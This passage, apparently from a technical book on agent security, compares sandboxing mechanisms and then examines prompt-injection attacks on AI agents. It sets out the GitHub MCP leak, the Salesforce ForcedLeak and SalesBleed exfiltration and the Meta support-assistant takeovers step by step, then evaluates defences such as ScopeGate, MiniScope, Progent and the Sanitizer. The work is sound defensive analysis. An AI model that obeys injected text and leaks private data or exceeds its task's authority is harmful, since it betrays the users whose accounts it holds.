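On Windows, Chromium's sandbox runs the renderer under an identity that appears on no access list. This blocks access to every object that has a list, but the renderer can still reach objects without one. Most of the sandbox's 22,350 lines of code forward legitimate requests to a trusted process, which decides whether to carry them out. On Linux, the seccomp mechanism filters system calls. At the time, it allowed a process only to read, write and exit, so Chromium's developers had to write more than a thousand lines of assembly code by hand to forward everything else to a trusted part of the same process.

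Capsicum's own designers made this comparison, which favours Capsicum, and the line counts don't measure equal amounts of work. The 100 lines rely on message-passing code that Chromium's developers had written for other systems. SELinux needed only twice as many lines, so its difference from Capsicum lies in how much a compromised renderer could reach. The designers also acknowledged that keeping the policy inside the program leaves an auditor no separate statement of the permitted access to check. The figures describe Chromium in 2010, and Linux has since extended Seccomp so that programs can choose which system calls to allow.

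### Why most programs still use ambient authority

For *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, Alhindi and Hallett (2024) searched the source code of software packages for calls to sandboxing mechanisms. In FreeBSD 13.2, 43 of 30,763 packages used Capsicum directly. Only 34 called `cap_enter()`, so the other nine restricted some file descriptors but kept their access to global names. They did not search tools that ship with FreeBSD itself, such as tcpdump. However, after a clean installation, only 3 of the 47 running processes used Capsicum.

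Capabilities alone do not explain the low figures, since less than 1% of packages in two Linux distributions used Seccomp, which does not use capabilities. OpenBSD, a related system, has simpler calls, Pledge and Unveil, which let a program declare the broad kinds of operation and the directories it needs. After installation, 33 of 36 OpenBSD processes used them, but only 1.48% of packages did. OpenBSD's own developers had sandboxed nearly everything that starts with the system, while most developers of other software had not sandboxed theirs.

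Libraries are one obstacle, because a program that never calls `open()` itself may still depend on library functions that open files by name, often when first used, as the DNS code does. Even starting a program in capability mode requires a workaround. The kernel normally opens the linker, which loads the program's libraries, using a path stored in the executable file. Capsicum's own library instead starts the linker directly and gives it descriptors for the directories that hold the libraries.

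Existing programs may also need restructuring. The developer of gmid, a small server that delivers pages and runs scripts, needed 28 lines of code to sandbox it with Capsicum, 96 with Pledge and Unveil, and 549 with Seccomp. But under Capsicum and Seccomp the scripts would have inherited the server's restrictions, so he first split the server into two processes and left the one that starts scripts outside the sandbox. Pledge and Unveil don't pass on their restrictions this way, so he could use them to sandbox both processes. Watson and colleagues called this burden on programmers the largest problem with Capsicum and similar approaches.

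Someone also has to decide what each program needs. FreeBSD's *CAP_ENTER(2)*, the manual page for the call, describes this task as "tricky". In *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025), seven developers experienced with Seccomp sandboxed the same application, and each produced a different solution. Watson and colleagues recommend running a program and tracing the requests that fail. The trace covers only the features used during that run, so a rarely used feature may break later. According to FreeBSD's *Bug 210031* (2016), tcpdump could no longer start new capture files on a schedule after a developer misspelt the setting that enabled its code for creating files in capability mode.

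Other projects build capabilities into different layers. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel that controls access to all its objects through capabilities. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) still classes it as a research system. CHERI makes the processor enforce capabilities for regions of memory. In 2026 CheriBSD, the version of FreeBSD adapted to CHERI, still ran on the prototype Morello processor. WASI lets programs compiled to the portable WebAssembly format access files through directories that their host has opened for them. In 2020 the developers of CloudABI, a Capsicum-based interface that had attracted little interest, deprecated it in favour of WASI.

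## GitHub and Salesforce, 2025: demonstrated attacks on agents with broad access

Unlike tcpdump under Capsicum, an agent often has to keep opening files after it reads untrusted text, and its credential may give it access to everything its user can access. In 2025, researchers showed how an attacker could exploit this in two widely used products, GitHub's connector for AI agents and Salesforce's Agentforce. Both teams tested their attacks on data they had set up themselves, and both work for companies that sell security products for agents. Neither team reported an attack success rate, so it's unclear how often the attacks would work.

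### A public issue and private repositories

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone on the site can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. A pull request proposes a change to a repository's files, and anyone can read the pull requests in a public repository. GitHub's official MCP server offers these functions to agents as tools.

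In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used this server to connect a demonstration account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application. The account had a public repository with a Pacman game and several private repositories with personal projects and information. The researchers filed an issue in the public repository. It appeared to suggest improvements to the project's documentation, but it contained instructions for the agent to gather information from the owner's other repositories and publish it.

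The attack began when the user asked the agent, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the public repository's open issues. The agent fetched them, and the attacker's text entered its context. The agent then read private repositories and put what it found into a pull request on the Pacman project. The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

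The researchers did not need a bug in the server. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the server worked on the user's account, which gave the agent access to private data as well. Every check on the way therefore passed:

| Action | Authority the task needed | Authority the agent held | Check | Why it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the public issues | Read issues in one repository | Read the user's public and private repositories | May this account read the repository? | The user owns it |
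| Read private repositories | None | The same | May this account read them? | The user owns them too |
| Open a pull request | None | Write to the public repository | May this account write there? | The user may change their own project |
| Run each tool call | Approval for reading the issues | Approval for every call, if the user had chosen "Always Allow" | Has the user approved this call? | The user had approved it in advance |

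Only the last check, the user's confirmation, could have compared a call with the user's request. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, and someone who had asked about a Pacman game might have noticed a request to read a private project. In DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, Milanta and Beurer-Kellner said that developers could avoid the attack by checking each action carefully. They suspected that many choose "Always Allow" instead, but did not measure how many.

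The safety training of Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, did not prevent the attack. Invariant Labs also reports that many off-the-shelf injection detectors missed it, but does not name them or give figures.

### A web form and an expired domain

Companies use Salesforce's software to keep records of customers and leads (potential customers). Agentforce adds AI agents that can look up these records and act on them. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put a form on its website that turns a visitor's entries into a lead record.

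Researchers at Noma Labs found a way to steal data through this form. They told Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and published the attack on 25 September under the name ForcedLeak. They rated its severity 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale, in a report that Nytro reposted on a forum (*ForcedLeak*, 2025).

The researchers first asked Agentforce what colour red and yellow make. It answered "Orange", which showed that it would answer questions unrelated to Salesforce. They then looked for a form field with enough room for instructions. The name, company and email fields had limits of 40 to 80 characters, but the description field allowed 42,000.

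They wrote a list of questions in that field, as a prospective customer might. In one, they asked for the email addresses of the company's other leads. The list also included an instruction for the agent to end its reply with an image whose web address contained those email addresses.

The text stayed in the database until an employee asked Agentforce to check the lead, answer the person's questions and draft an email to them. This ordinary request gave the agent a legitimate reason to act on questions in the record. A rule against following any request in a lead's description would have prevented the attack, but the agent could not then have answered the person's questions.

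When the employee's browser displayed the reply, it tried to load the image. This sent the image's full URL, including the stolen email addresses, to the server named in the URL. The agent did not need a tool for sending data, because its authority extended to every server from which the browser would load an image.

Salesforce limited those servers with a Content Security Policy, a list of permitted domains that the browser enforces. One domain on the list, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired. The researchers bought it for $5 and set up a server to record incoming requests.

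| Action | Authority the task needed | Authority the agent held | Check | Why it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store the visitor's text | None | None, because the visitor submitted it | Does the text fit the field? | The description field accepts 42,000 characters |
| Look up lead records | Read one lead | Read other leads, including their email addresses | May the agent query leads? | Its permission was not limited to the lead the employee named |
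| Display an image in the reply | Display text and draft an email | Cause the browser to contact any listed domain | Is the image's domain on the list? | Salesforce had not removed the expired domain |

The check compared only domain names, so the domain Salesforce had approved under its previous owner remained approved after the researchers bought it. The list also permitted any address under amazonaws.com, where Amazon's customers host their own material, so an attacker may not have needed the expired domain.

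Salesforce took the domain back and began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for Agentforce's output (The Hacker News, 2025). Both measures restrict where data can go, but not which records an agent can read.

In April 2026, Capsule Security demonstrated attacks through public forms on both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). In the Agentforce attack, as longform.social describes it, the agent retrieved lead records and emailed them out, so the attacker did not need an image to get the data out.

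In September 2026, Zenity Labs published SalesBleed, an attack that began with the same kind of lead form. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* reports that it extracted company names and deal sizes through DNS, much as a compromised tcpdump could. This bypassed the trusted-address control Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak. Salesforce fixed the bypass on 18 August. Zenity noted that the injected text could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach.

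### Why a correct access check does not stop injection

The GitHub attack shows most clearly why ambient permissions fail when an attacker can influence the model:

1. An access check considers the account that makes a call, the operation and the resource. It passes if the account has permission to perform that operation on that resource.
2. Injected text can change the operation and the resource that the model puts in the call.
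3. The harness sends the changed call with the same credential as before, so the account stays the same.
4. The check therefore passes for anything the account may do, even if it has nothing to do with the user's task.

The permission check refuses only calls that the account isn't allowed to make. An attacker who controls the model's next call can therefore choose any operation the account permits, including operations the task doesn't need. In the GitHub demonstration, the task required reading the issues of one public repository, but the account could also read private repositories and write to the public one.

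Training can make the second step rarer, but when it does happen, the access check provides no protection within *P*.

For a single fixed task, *P* was too large, and an ordinary account with fewer permissions would have been just as safe. But a person asks an agent to do many different things, and if the agent always acts as that person, *P* has to cover all of them. An administrator could create a separate account for each task, but would need to know in advance what each task required.

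Each permission may also look reasonable by itself. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* attributes the attack to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. The user might well have wanted the agent to read a private repository and open a public pull request at different times. The leak required both actions in the same run, after the agent had read the attacker's text. A check that examines each call separately cannot detect this combination.

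### How an agent differs from a misled compiler

In both the GitHub attack and the case of Hardy's compiler, an outsider without access to a resource influenced a program that had access, and the system correctly found that the program had permission.

But the compiler's attacker was its user, so requiring both the user and the compiler to have permission would have protected the billing file. That requirement would not have helped on GitHub, because the user running the agent was the victim and was allowed to read the private repositories.

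The compiler's attacker also controlled much less than someone who files a malicious issue. The attacker could fill in only one file name and had to know what the billing file was called, while the compiler's fixed code determined everything else. Someone who files a malicious issue can influence which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what content. They don't need to know the name of any private repository, because they can describe what they want and let the agent find it.

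This difference also weakens Hardy's remedy. The compiler's code fixes which capability serves which purpose, but in an agent the model's output determines this at run time, and injected text can affect that output. An agent with separate capabilities for reading private files and publishing text can still read a file and then publish its contents. The only reliable way to prevent an agent from misusing a capability is to withhold it.

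### The GitHub task with a capability for one repository

In the demonstration, the user asked about the issues in one named repository. A harness could create the necessary capabilities before the agent reads any of them:

```
repo = account.repository("public-repo")    # uses the user's full token
issues = attenuate(repo, list_issues, read_issue)
start_agent(tools = [issues.list, issues.read])
```

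The user has to supply the repository name in the first line, perhaps by choosing it from a menu. The agent has not yet seen the attacker's text. The agent then calls `issues.read(12)`, which takes no repository name. Injected text can still cause the model to write the name of a private repository, but neither tool can use it, so the harness has reduced *P* to *T*.

How much this prevents depends on the task:

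| User's task | Capabilities the agent gets | What becomes impossible | What an attacker could still cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the open issues | List and read issues in the public repository | Reading private repositories or opening a pull request | A false summary, or one that leaves out a serious bug |
| Fix a reported bug | The same, plus read the code and open pull requests there | Reading or changing any other repository | A pull request that contains harmful code, or private text already in the agent's context |
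| Fix the bug with code from a private repository | The same, plus read that private repository | Reading or changing the user's remaining repositories | A public pull request that reveals the private code |

In the third case, the original attack works again against one private repository, because the agent needs to read private code and write in public, and the capabilities do not specify which parts of the code it may publish.

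The protection from the redesign also depends on what else the agent can use. If it can run commands on the user's computer and read the file that stores the full token, it can bypass the restricted tools. An email tool would give it another way to send information out. Even the agent that only summarises issues could leak something the user typed earlier in the conversation if the application loads images from any address the model writes.

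GitHub already offers something close to this design. In a Hacker News discussion, *GitHub MCP exploited*, the commenter losvedir pointed out that users can create an access token for a single repository. Such a token would have stopped the demonstrated attack. For a task in one repository, it protects the user about as well as the capability does, because the agent still names the repository in each call but only that repository's name works.

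The two designs differ more when tasks change. A user would have to create a token for each task and connect it before starting the agent. If they made one token for ten repositories instead, the agent could name any of the ten in any call. A harness can create capabilities for each request without giving the user a new token to manage.

Invariant Labs considers token permissions too rigid and recommends a rule in the harness, which its own product, Guardrails, can enforce. Once the agent has used one repository, the rule blocks calls to any other for the rest of the session. This would also have stopped the demonstrated attack, but it would block any legitimate task that involves two repositories.

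Even with the rule, the agent's credential still covers the whole account. The rule compares repository names in a listed set of tool calls, so a tool that searches all repositories without taking a repository name would need its own rule. If a developer forgets to write that rule, the agent can read private data. With capabilities, the comparable mistake is forgetting to provide the search tool, which leaves the agent unable to search, and the user finds out because the task fails.

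### The Instagram account takeovers of 2026

An attacker may not need to hide instructions when an agent accepts requests from the public. Noma Labs described a related problem in September 2026. According to Rankiteo's *Noma Labs*, outsiders could obtain confidential company data by sending routine requests to agents through support inboxes and web forms.

Attackers used Meta's AI support assistant, which helped people who could no longer log in, to take over Instagram accounts. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) describes how they used VPN services to appear to be in the same area as an account's owner, then asked the assistant to link the account to their own email address. Meta's system sent a password reset link to that address, and the attacker chose a new password.

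Meta gave the figure of 20,225 accounts in a breach notification first reported by Whittaker (2026) in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. The notification dates the start of the incident to 17 April 2026, and Meta found the flaw on 31 May. Meta calls the figure an upper bound because some of the requests may have come from the real owners, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026). Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* relays a New York Times report that the flaw affected about 34,000 users, roughly 20,000 of whom had their accounts compromised.

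The sources also differ on whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected users. Early coverage, such as Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), reported that it did not. Meta later stated that attackers could log in only if the account owner had not turned it on.

The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts* cites a security blog that described the incident as a textbook confused deputy attack. The description fits because the attackers had no right to reset these passwords and got a system with that right to do it for them. The attackers typed their requests directly to the assistant, so this was not indirect prompt injection.

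This attack also differed from the one on GitHub, which succeeded because a correct check passed. According to Meta, the assistant "worked properly", but a bug in separate code meant that the system never compared the attacker's email address with the one on the account. Meta has an interest in blaming ordinary code rather than its AI, but outside reports of the attack are consistent with this explanation. Without that comparison, even a model immune to manipulation could have passed on the request and triggered the reset.

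In the simplest case, a capability could have removed the need for the comparison. Meta's recovery system could give the assistant a capability that can send one account's reset link only to the email address already on file. An attacker could then trigger an unwanted email to the owner but could not receive the link.

Some owners have also lost access to their old email address and need a way to register a new one. The recovery system would have to check their identity and then issue them a more powerful capability, and an attacker who passed the check would get the same capability. The Decoder repeats the blog's claim that when Meta's system asked for a video selfie, attackers made one by running the victim's public Instagram photos through an AI video generator.

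## Agent frameworks that expose tools first and restrict calls later

Meta's system failed to compare the email address in a request with the address on file. Developers who build their own agents usually start from a framework, a library that supplies a ready-made harness, and register the tools that the agent may use. The framework doesn't make a similar comparison for them, so they can easily leave it out.

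Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public source code of three such products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. All three limit which tools the model can call, but by default none checks a call's argument values against a policy before running it. Mellafe Zuvic calls limiting the tools "capability gating", but access to a tool is not a capability for one particular resource. For example, an agent with a refund tool can request a refund for any payment that the developer's key can refund.

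### From the model's output to the tool

In LangChain's older code path, a parser turns the model's output into a tool name and arguments. The framework looks up the name in a table of registered tools, usually checks that the arguments have the right types, and runs the tool. LangGraph follows the same steps. Developers can attach callbacks to these steps, but a callback's return value doesn't block the call. They can also require human approval, which is off by default.

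LlamaIndex's multi-agent workflow checks that the requested tool exists, then passes it the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, the framework reports this to the model and continues, without treating the request as a security event.

Stripe's toolkit restricts calls through a list of permitted actions and the permissions of the developer's Stripe key. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, currency, customer or redirect address the model supplies. The audit covered only public code, and Stripe's remote MCP server may make further checks.

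Mellafe Zuvic does not claim that these are vulnerabilities. The frameworks leave authorization to the developer, and to some extent they have to, since LangChain's maintainers cannot know which bank accounts a merchant has verified. But a framework could refuse to run a tool that moves money until the developer has supplied a policy for it. Some toolkits at least provide a place to add such a policy. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes how an extension in Pi, a toolkit for coding agents, can inspect each call and block it before it runs.

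Letting the model choose which tool to call causes problems even without an attacker. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

### One payout call, with and without a check

To test LangChain's default behaviour, Mellafe Zuvic built two tools for a simulated merchant, one for issuing refunds and one for changing the account that receives the merchant's income. He then supplied a fixed model output, standing in for a model that had followed an injected instruction:

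```
update_payout_account(account="acct_ATTACKER_999")
```

LangChain looked up `update_payout_account` among the registered tools and ran it, so the simulated merchant's income would now go to the attacker. The type check didn't block the call because the attacker's account number, like the merchant's, is a valid string.

Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a program he wrote to sit between the model and the tools. In simplified form, it works like this:

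```
decide(tool, args):
    if tool is not in the policy:                   deny
    if a restricted argument is not on its list:    deny
    if an amount is not a finite number
       between 0 and the tool's ceiling:            deny
    if the tool requires an idempotency key
       and the context has none:                    deny
    otherwise:                                      allow
    (any error during these checks:                 deny)
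```

An idempotency key is a value that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request, so that a retry doesn't pay twice. The payout call passed the first check because the policy includes the tool. It failed the second because the only account on the list was `acct_MERCHANT_001`, so the tool did not run and the request never reached the payment service.

Injected text can change the account in the model's proposal, so the protection works only if that text cannot also change the list. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires the operator to write the policy and allows no model output to contribute to it, even indirectly.

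ScopeGate authorizes each call, but the tool behind it still has the merchant's full key. Any code that reaches the payment service by another route bypasses the check. If there is only one verified account, a developer could get similar protection from a tool that takes no account argument and always pays that account. If there are twenty, ScopeGate can establish that the model chose one of them, but not that it chose the one the user meant. The Tymshare compiler had the same problem with its statistics file, which it was always allowed to write to.

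### How much the ScopeGate tests establish

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 calls designed to slip past the checks, using altered spellings, invisible characters, wrong types, impossible amounts and missing keys. ScopeGate allowed none of them. An earlier version had allowed a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for undefined results. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a rule such as `if amount > ceiling: deny` lets it through. The current version requires the amount to be a finite number within the range.

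He also had a language model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and told the model why each call had failed. The model made 29 unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate denied them all. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. In a simulated payment service on WhatsApp, two cheaper models attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate stopped every attempt.

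These zeros are not very surprising, because a program that compares a value with a fixed list can fail only if the comparison has a bug or the attacker can achieve something with values on the list. The 48 calls mostly test for bugs, which the NaN case shows is worthwhile, but they provide little evidence about attacks that use permitted values. For example, ScopeGate's published algorithm checks each amount separately, so several refunds below the ceiling could together exceed it.

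The evidence also comes from one author, who wrote the control, the attacks and the tests, and simulated every payment. The LangChain test used a fixed model output, so it shows what the framework does with a malicious call but not how often a model would produce one. ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls. If the calls were independent, it could still refuse up to about 26% of harmless calls, at 95% confidence.

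### What OAuth and MCP leave undecided

A service can also limit an agent through the credential it accepts. Most services that agents connect to use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on a user's account without learning the user's password. The application sends the user to the service's login page, the user agrees to a list of permissions, and the service gives the application a token to include with every request. Each permission, called a scope, covers a set of operations, such as reading calendar events.

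A scope usually covers a kind of action without limiting its details. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes this as the difference between an operator, such as "initiate a transfer", and an operation, which also has a recipient and an amount. Finer scopes would help with some tasks, as GitHub's tokens for single repositories do. But if a user asks an agent to pay the amount on an invoice to the supplier in the address book, the permitted recipient and amount depend on two documents the agent has yet to read, so no scope the service defined in advance can express them.

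MCP builds its authorization on OAuth. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, so the specification's requirements affect many agents. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. HTTP servers that support it should follow the specification. Programs that communicate through standard input and output, typically on the user's own computer, should instead take credentials from their environment, which can give them all the authority those credentials carry.

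For servers that use MCP's authorization, the July 2026 release tightened the rules for handling credentials. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that clients must now check the issuer's identity when an authorization response includes it, and must not reuse their client credentials with a different authorization server. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the specification also recommends that clients start with few scopes and request more as they need them.

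For a single refund, the division of responsibility looks like this:

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Did the right authorization server issue this token? | OAuth and MCP's rules |
| Does the token permit refunds? | The token's scopes, which the server checks |
| May the agent refund this payment, for this amount? | Whatever check the developer adds |
| Does the user still want the refund now? | A confirmation step, if the developer adds one |

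WorkOS, which sells login and authorization services, illustrates the last two rows with an agent that calls `delete_production_database` using an administrator scope the user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and the scope is sufficient, so the call goes ahead. MCP's step-up authorization obtains a missing scope but does not require a person to confirm a particular action.

Within its scopes, then, an OAuth token usually gives an agent ambient authority over every email or payment it can name.

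### Choosing the smallest set of scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes scopes as the unit of permission and tries to give an agent as few as possible. The agent starts with none and submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope works out the smallest permissions that cover the plan, and the user decides whether to grant any that are missing. MiniScope keeps the real credentials and checks each call against the granted scopes before forwarding it.

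Finding the smallest set is difficult because services often accept several scopes for the same method, as Google Calendar does for 24 of its 37 methods. Suppose a plan needs methods *a* and *b*. One scope permits *a* and *c*, another permits *b* and *d*, and a third permits *a*, *b* and *e*. Choosing the narrowest scope for each method gives the first two scopes, which together permit four methods, while the third scope alone permits three.

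MiniScope treats this as an optimisation problem. Let *x*(*v*) be 1 if MiniScope selects scope *v* and 0 otherwise, and let cost(*v*) be the number of methods that *v* permits. A solver minimises the sum of cost(*v*) · *x*(*v*) while ensuring that the selected scopes cover every call in the plan.

MiniScope counts the methods a scope permits but ignores which data those methods reach. Google has one scope for reading public events and another for reading events on calendars the user owns. Both permit the same methods, so MiniScope treats them as equivalent, although the second exposes far more private information. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their optimal set of scopes is the only one.

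The solver was still much more reliable than a language model at choosing scopes. Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications and gave several models the same task. Proprietary models matched the solver's answer in 70–83% of cases, and open-source models in 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the agent's running time.

They also compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's own connectors requested in 2025 with the ones their tools needed. Six connectors requested too much:

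| Connector | Methods the requested scopes permit | Methods MiniScope's scopes permit |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

OpenAI presented ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors as read-only, but they requested permission to change and delete emails and events. The connectors gave the model no deletion tool, so injected text could not directly use that permission. However, a bug in the connector or any tool that OpenAI added later could have used it.

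MiniScope does not prevent misuse within a scope the user has granted. If a user has let an agent send email, injected text can change the recipient and MiniScope will let the message through. Zhu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantee, and they measured permissions, delay and user effort but not attack success.

### When people approve too much

MiniScope depends on the user to notice a bad request. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to answer an email about a film night, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. MiniScope first asks for permission to read mail. Once the agent has read the email, its new plan includes a deletion, so MiniScope asks for full access to Gmail. The user refuses and the attack fails, but the reply is not sent either. The example assumes the user realises that answering an email should not require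 full access, but someone in a hurry might conclude that it does.

Agent products differ in how often they request user approval. When people connect their own MCP servers to Claude, it shows them each call with its arguments. OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs low-risk operations by itself and requests approval for others, such as network access. Connectors for services like Gmail require approval once, during setup. Users who see every call can catch a wrong recipient, but they may soon stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. Approving a scope during setup interrupts them only once, but they can't check individual calls.

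Grouping calls by scope reduces the interruptions. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests, with users ranging from careless to very cautious, and found that 18–60% of requests needed a confirmation. A simulated user guided by security advice had to confirm a quarter as often as when each method needed separate approval. The simulation couldn't measure whether real people would read the prompts. Zhu and colleagues decided against asking about individual recipients and files, partly because they feared users would approve everything.

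### Rules about argument values

Restricting arguments without asking the user each time requires rules. The simplest are denylists, which name the calls to refuse. A denylist can reliably block one known operation, such as a tool that deletes a database. It works poorly when there are many ways to do the same harm. If a coding agent may run shell commands, a rule against `cat keys.txt` does not stop `head keys.txt`. Similarly, no merchant can list every account an attacker might open. Hardy rejected the same approach for the Tymshare compiler.

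*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a check that, like a denylist, searches the steps a call would make possible for high-privilege tool names and administrative terms. The check never stopped a malicious call in the paper's evaluation. Other checks in the same system refused calls to tools outside the user's plan and flagged arguments outside their expected range.

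An allowlist avoids the need to predict attacks, but somebody has to write one for each task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives this work to a language model, which first writes rules based on the user's request and the available tools, before the agent has read anything untrusted. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as "allow `send_slack_msg` when `to` is alice". Ordinary code checks every call against the rules and blocks any call that matches none.

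The initial rules are often too narrow, because the agent learns what it has to do along the way. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The rules then develop as follows:

| What the agent has just read | Proposed change to the rules | How Progent treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Allow a search for Alice's email | Initial policy |
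| The list, which asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack | Also allow reading email, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack | Expansion, needs approval |
| The user's Slack name, alice | Allow Slack messages only to alice | Narrowing, automatic |
| Recent emails, one of which tells the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker | None, or allow sending email if the injection deceives the model | No change, or an expansion that needs approval |

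Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, rather than a language model to decide whether a policy change is an expansion. Let A(*P*) be the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*), meaning it allows nothing the old policy refused. The solver checks this for every possible argument. The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow unless somebody approves an expansion, even if an attacker controls the model that proposes the changes.

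This resembles attenuation but guarantees less than it may appear to. The solver checks whether the new rules permit more than the old ones, but not whether the remaining permissions are the right ones. Suppose the current rules allow Slack messages to anyone, and a malicious tool result causes the model to identify the attacker as the correct recipient. A rule that allows messages only to the attacker is narrower, so Progent applies it automatically.

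### What Progent's results measure

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which tool results contain injected instructions. The share of attacked runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's task fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in utility. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining ASB failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules reduced attack success on ASB to zero.

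In these main experiments, Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore had no effect on expansions, and the 1.0% mainly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the rules. The initial rules accounted for most of the reduction, lowering attack success to 2.5% without any updates. Denying every expansion was safer than approving every one, and attack success fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion.

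Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a user would see far fewer prompts than if they had to approve every call. But expansions are the hardest updates to judge. In the to-do example, the legitimate expansion and the malicious one both come from the text of an email. The user has to decide whether Alice's list calls for posting to Slack, and a reviewer in an experiment may consider this more carefully than a user who wants the job done.

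Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no model output may shape the policy would exclude Progent. He argues that an injection able to corrupt a call could also corrupt the rules for it. This objection is weak against rules written from the user's request before the agent has read untrusted text. It is stronger against later updates, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that malicious tool results could lead Progent to relax its rules. The solver prevents this for expansions only if whoever approves them rejects the malicious ones. A purely hand-written policy avoids the risk, but an operator could hardly write one in advance for every to-do list a user might receive.

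*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging such systems by the attacks they prevent and also by wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users. MiniScope's evaluation measures the burden on users but does not include attacks. Progent's evaluation covers attacks and utility, and reports how many updates would need approval. Neither measures how well ordinary users decide what to approve.

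### Filtering the text and training the model

The other approach is to stop the model from following injected text. The harness can run an injection classifier, a model trained to recognise malicious instructions, on each tool result and abandon the task if the classifier finds any. Shi and colleagues tested three classifiers on AgentDojo, and all of them missed many attacks and raised many false alarms.

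Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tried a gentler filter. Their Sanitizer is a language model that reads each tool result along with the user's request and rewrites the result without any suspected instructions. The agent sees only the rewritten version and can carry on with its task. They compared it with a classifier on AgentDojo and on τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks to which they added attacks that steal data. They counted an attack as successful if the agent followed the injected instructions or did something else unsafe. With GPT-4o as the agent, the results were:

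| Defence | AgentDojo, attack success | AgentDojo, utility without attacks | τ-bench, attack success | τ-bench, utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 56.1% | 51.7% |
| Classifier | 8.0% | 41.5% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 74.1% | 0% | 59.1% |

The classifier stopped most attacks, but in doing so it often disrupted the user's tasks. The Sanitizer did much better with a single prompt and no policy, which makes it a serious competitor to more elaborate designs. It can also remove an injection that would only change the agent's answer, such as an instruction to write a false summary, which neither ScopeGate nor Progent attempts to do.

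In their abstract, Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim perfect security on all four benchmarks, but the Sanitizer left attack success at 16.3% on ASB. They attribute this to the benchmark, which counts any use of an attacker's tool as a success, even if the tool is harmless. ASB also adds those tools to the agent's selection when the agent has not chosen them. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, attack success without any defence fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. This weakens Progent's ASB result too, because much of the 70.3% attack success measured without Progent probably came from the same flaw.

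The researchers then attacked the Sanitizer with increasingly sophisticated injections, ending with ones that a language model reworded over ten rounds in response to the defence. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, 30% of these attacks succeeded. PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find and delete injections, let 75.5% through.

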